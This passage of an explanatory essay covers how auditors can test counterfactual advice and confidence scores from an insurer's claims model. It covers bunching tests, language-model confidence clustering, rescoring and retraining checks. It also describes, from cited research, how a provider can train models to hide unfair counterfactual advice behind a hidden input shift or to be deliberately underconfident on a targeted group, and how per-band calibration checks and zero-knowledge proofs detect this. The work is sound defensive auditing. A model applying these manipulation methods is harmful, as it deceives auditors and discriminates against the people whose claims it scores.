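An auditor can find some faults before any claimant sees the advice, for example with the test described earlier. Antorán and colleagues treated a generative model as the truth and trained both the network and CLUE's autoencoder on artificial data from it. They then took new artificial cases that left the network uncertain and checked whether CLUE's suggestions lowered the true uncertainty as well as the network's.

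The generative model can measure aleatoric uncertainty (from noise) but not epistemic uncertainty (from what the network has not learned). For epistemic uncertainty, the researchers instead checked whether the network's prediction error fell.

"Getting a CLUE" compares CLUE with the linear method from its user study and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with the values a generative model predicts from the remaining features. Each score combines how much uncertainty or error the method removes with how much it changes the input, and ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

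| Data | Epistemic: linear | Epistemic: CLUE | Epistemic: U-FIDO | Aleatoric: linear | Aleatoric: CLUE | Aleatoric: U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Digits | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

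CLUE and U-FIDO each came first in four of the ten comparisons. CLUE's clearest advantage was on the digits, which have by far the most features. A second version of the test measured how realistic the changed inputs were instead of how close they were to the originals. Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE did best on eight of ten tasks in that version, but their figures show six wins and a tie.

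On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the three methods tied on the test for epistemic uncertainty. None scored above 0.71 (1/√2), which is what a method would score by giving no advice and leaving every input unchanged. The network's predictions depended on only two of the seven features, age and previous convictions. Changing the other five could affect its confidence but never its answer.

The same data show why an auditor shouldn't rely on the network's own uncertainty. When the researchers repeated the comparison on real cases, the linear method lowered that uncertainty by 0.265 and CLUE by only 0.014. But the linear method's suggestions averaged 7.98 units from the nearest real case, compared with 0.07 for CLUE's.

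The test could favour CLUE because the test's "truth" comes from the same family of models as CLUE's autoencoder. The researchers argue that these models are flexible enough to give little advantage, and that U-FIDO uses one too. The comparison between CLUE and U-FIDO is therefore fairly safe, but the test could still favour CLUE over the linear method, which doesn't use such a model.

The test also doesn't account for how claimants might respond to the advice. It treats a changed input as if it had arisen naturally, so a forged invoice counts as much as the invoices in the original data. And if the words "third party" did accompany valid claims in the insurer's old files, a generative model trained on those files would learn the connection, and the advice to add those words would pass the test. The test can therefore detect advice that exploits the network, but finding claimants who game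 the advice requires an audit of real claims.

### Scores just above the threshold

The easiest test to run on a live system needs only the final scores. As *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains, if people can't control their scores precisely, about as many should fall just above a cut-off as just below it. Suppose an insurer with a 90% cut-off finds 60 claims between 90% and 92% and 30 between 88% and 90%. If each claim were equally likely to land on either side, 60 or more of the 90 would land above the cut-off about once in a thousand times.

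As with the eligibility formula in Colombia, such a cluster shows only that people respond to the threshold. If an app advises people on how to reach 90%, a cluster is likely even if everyone follows the advice honestly.

A language model may produce the cluster without any gaming by claimants. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models that stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, while GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and the Llama 4 models most often gave 90. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. An insurer that used one of these models with a threshold of 90% would find a large cluster before anyone had tried to game it. The usual statistical tests also assume a continuous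 score, as *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points out, and these scores are far from continuous.

*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian public contracts, suggests a way to tell whether a spike is caused by a threshold or by rounding. The value above which an agency must hold a full tender varies by agency and year, and 28% of contracts have values in whole millions of pesos. Only a spike caused by the threshold should move when the threshold does. An insurer could randomly set the threshold at 87% for some claims and 90% for others, have the app aim its advice at each claim's threshold, and see whether the cluster moves.

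The absence of a cluster doesn't prove much either. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that the test can fail when people manipulate their scores in both directions. If some drivers push weak claims above 90% and as many others blur their photographs to get an adjuster, the number of claims on each side of 90% may still match.

Small samples can also hide a cluster. If 12 claims fall just above the threshold and 8 just below, the excess is 50%, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven half the time. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, reran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications. In over 44% of them, the data couldn't rule out a jump of 50% at the cut-off. He recommends reversing the burden of proof, so that the auditor must show that any jump is smaller than some harmless size.

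### Rescoring and retraining

An auditor can also give both versions of each claim to a second model that wasn't used to calculate the advice. If a change raises the first model's confidence from 70% to 92% but the second's only from 70% to 71%, the change probably exploited something peculiar to the first model. The auditor can run this test without knowing which claims were valid, so it can cover every claim and help the insurer choose which to investigate.

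Testing the advice on a second model can mislead in either direction. Two models trained on the same old files may share a mistake, such as giving higher confidence when the words "third party" appear, so bad advice can pass. Good advice may also fail. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, cite research showing that a counterfactual calculated for one model may not work on another that is equally accurate. For example, a second model that gives photographs little weight would hardly respond to a sharper photograph.

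Another test is whether the old advice would still work after the insurer retrains its model, which is called performative validity. To test this in simulations, König and colleagues split the people who had followed the advice into two halves. They used one half to train the updated model and scored the other half with both the old and new models. An insurer could do the same with its records. If the old model passed 80% of the second half and the new one passes 30%, the new model has probably learned that following the advice produces weak evidence.

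But the advice may also stop working because repair prices rose or a new type of car became popular. The insurer could separate these causes by training one update with the claims that followed advice and another without them, then comparing the results. It also needs the true outcomes for a sample of the advised claims, because the comparison will miss bad advice if the records count every automatic payment as a valid claim.

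### When the provider is at fault

The audit so far depends on the insurer having described its model and app accurately. The simplest way to check this is to make the recommended change to a test claim and score it again. If the app predicts 92% and the model gives 81%, the app may be using an outdated copy of the model.

Deliberate deception is harder to find. Many programs look for a counterfactual by changing the original input step by step to improve the score, and they stop at the first good solution. Slack and colleagues trained models that exploit this. When the search starts from the unaltered input, it ends at a distant solution, which makes the advice hard to follow. If the provider first shifts the input very slightly, the search finds a much closer solution. In their illustration, a lender's advice looks equally demanding for men and women, but a man gets easier advice if the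 lender adds half a year to his age before running the search.

They tested this on data about American communities, where the model predicts violent crime and an auditor compares the advice for majority-Black communities with the advice for others. With a standard search method, the average size of the recommended changes was 35.68 for majority-Black communities and 35.31 for the rest, so the model looked fair. After the hidden shift, the average for the rest fell by a factor of 20.1, to 1.76. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for a model trained without the manipulation, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

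That was the most extreme result. With three other search methods, the shift cut the cost by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, Slack and colleagues report reductions by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, though their average costs imply 1.6 to 3.0. All this advice was about decisions, not confidence. But CLUE's search also moves step by step from the original input, so a provider could probably manipulate confidence advice in the same way. An insurer could ask some drivers for one photograph and others for four documents, when the same photograph would have been enough for all.

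Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the largest effect from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model trained against that search was only 75.3% accurate. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also helped, though cutting the parameters to a quarter lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. An auditor who can run the search could start it from many points near each claim and see whether much easier advice turns up. This requires access to the provider's real model, and a dishonest provider might supply a different one.

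A provider can also tamper with the confidence itself. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be unsure about them, then sends them through a slow and demanding review. For applicants outside the chosen group, training works as usual. For those inside it, training pushes the probability of the correct answer towards

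*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*,

where *C* is the number of possible answers and *ε* is a small number that keeps the correct answer ahead. With two answers and an *ε* of 0.2, the target is 60%. The model still gives the right answer, but its confidence is too low for an automatic decision.

On one set of credit data, the researchers targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the total. Accuracy within the group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after it. Overall calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but it was 0.114 in the band around the target confidence. Checking calibration separately in each band therefore revealed the lender's discrimination, which a test of accuracy had not.

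The researchers therefore check calibration in each band on a set of reference cases with known answers. To stop the provider from substituting an honest model or inventing scores, they use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider commits to one model, then proves to the auditor, without revealing the model's internals, that this model produced the scores and that no band exceeds the permitted error.

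The proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes. The researchers give figures of 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case for a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. A thousand photographs would take nearly four days, which is a serious obstacle for an insurer whose model relies on pictures of cars.

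The proof guarantees that the calculation is correct, but not that the reference cases are well chosen. If they include few people from the targeted group, the manipulation is much harder to detect. Models also become miscalibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

A provider could also pass the test by making its model ignore useful evidence about a group. A model that assigns everyone in the group the same 70% confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still send every claim to an adjuster. To catch this, an auditor could train another model on the same records to see whether they justify higher confidence for the same people.
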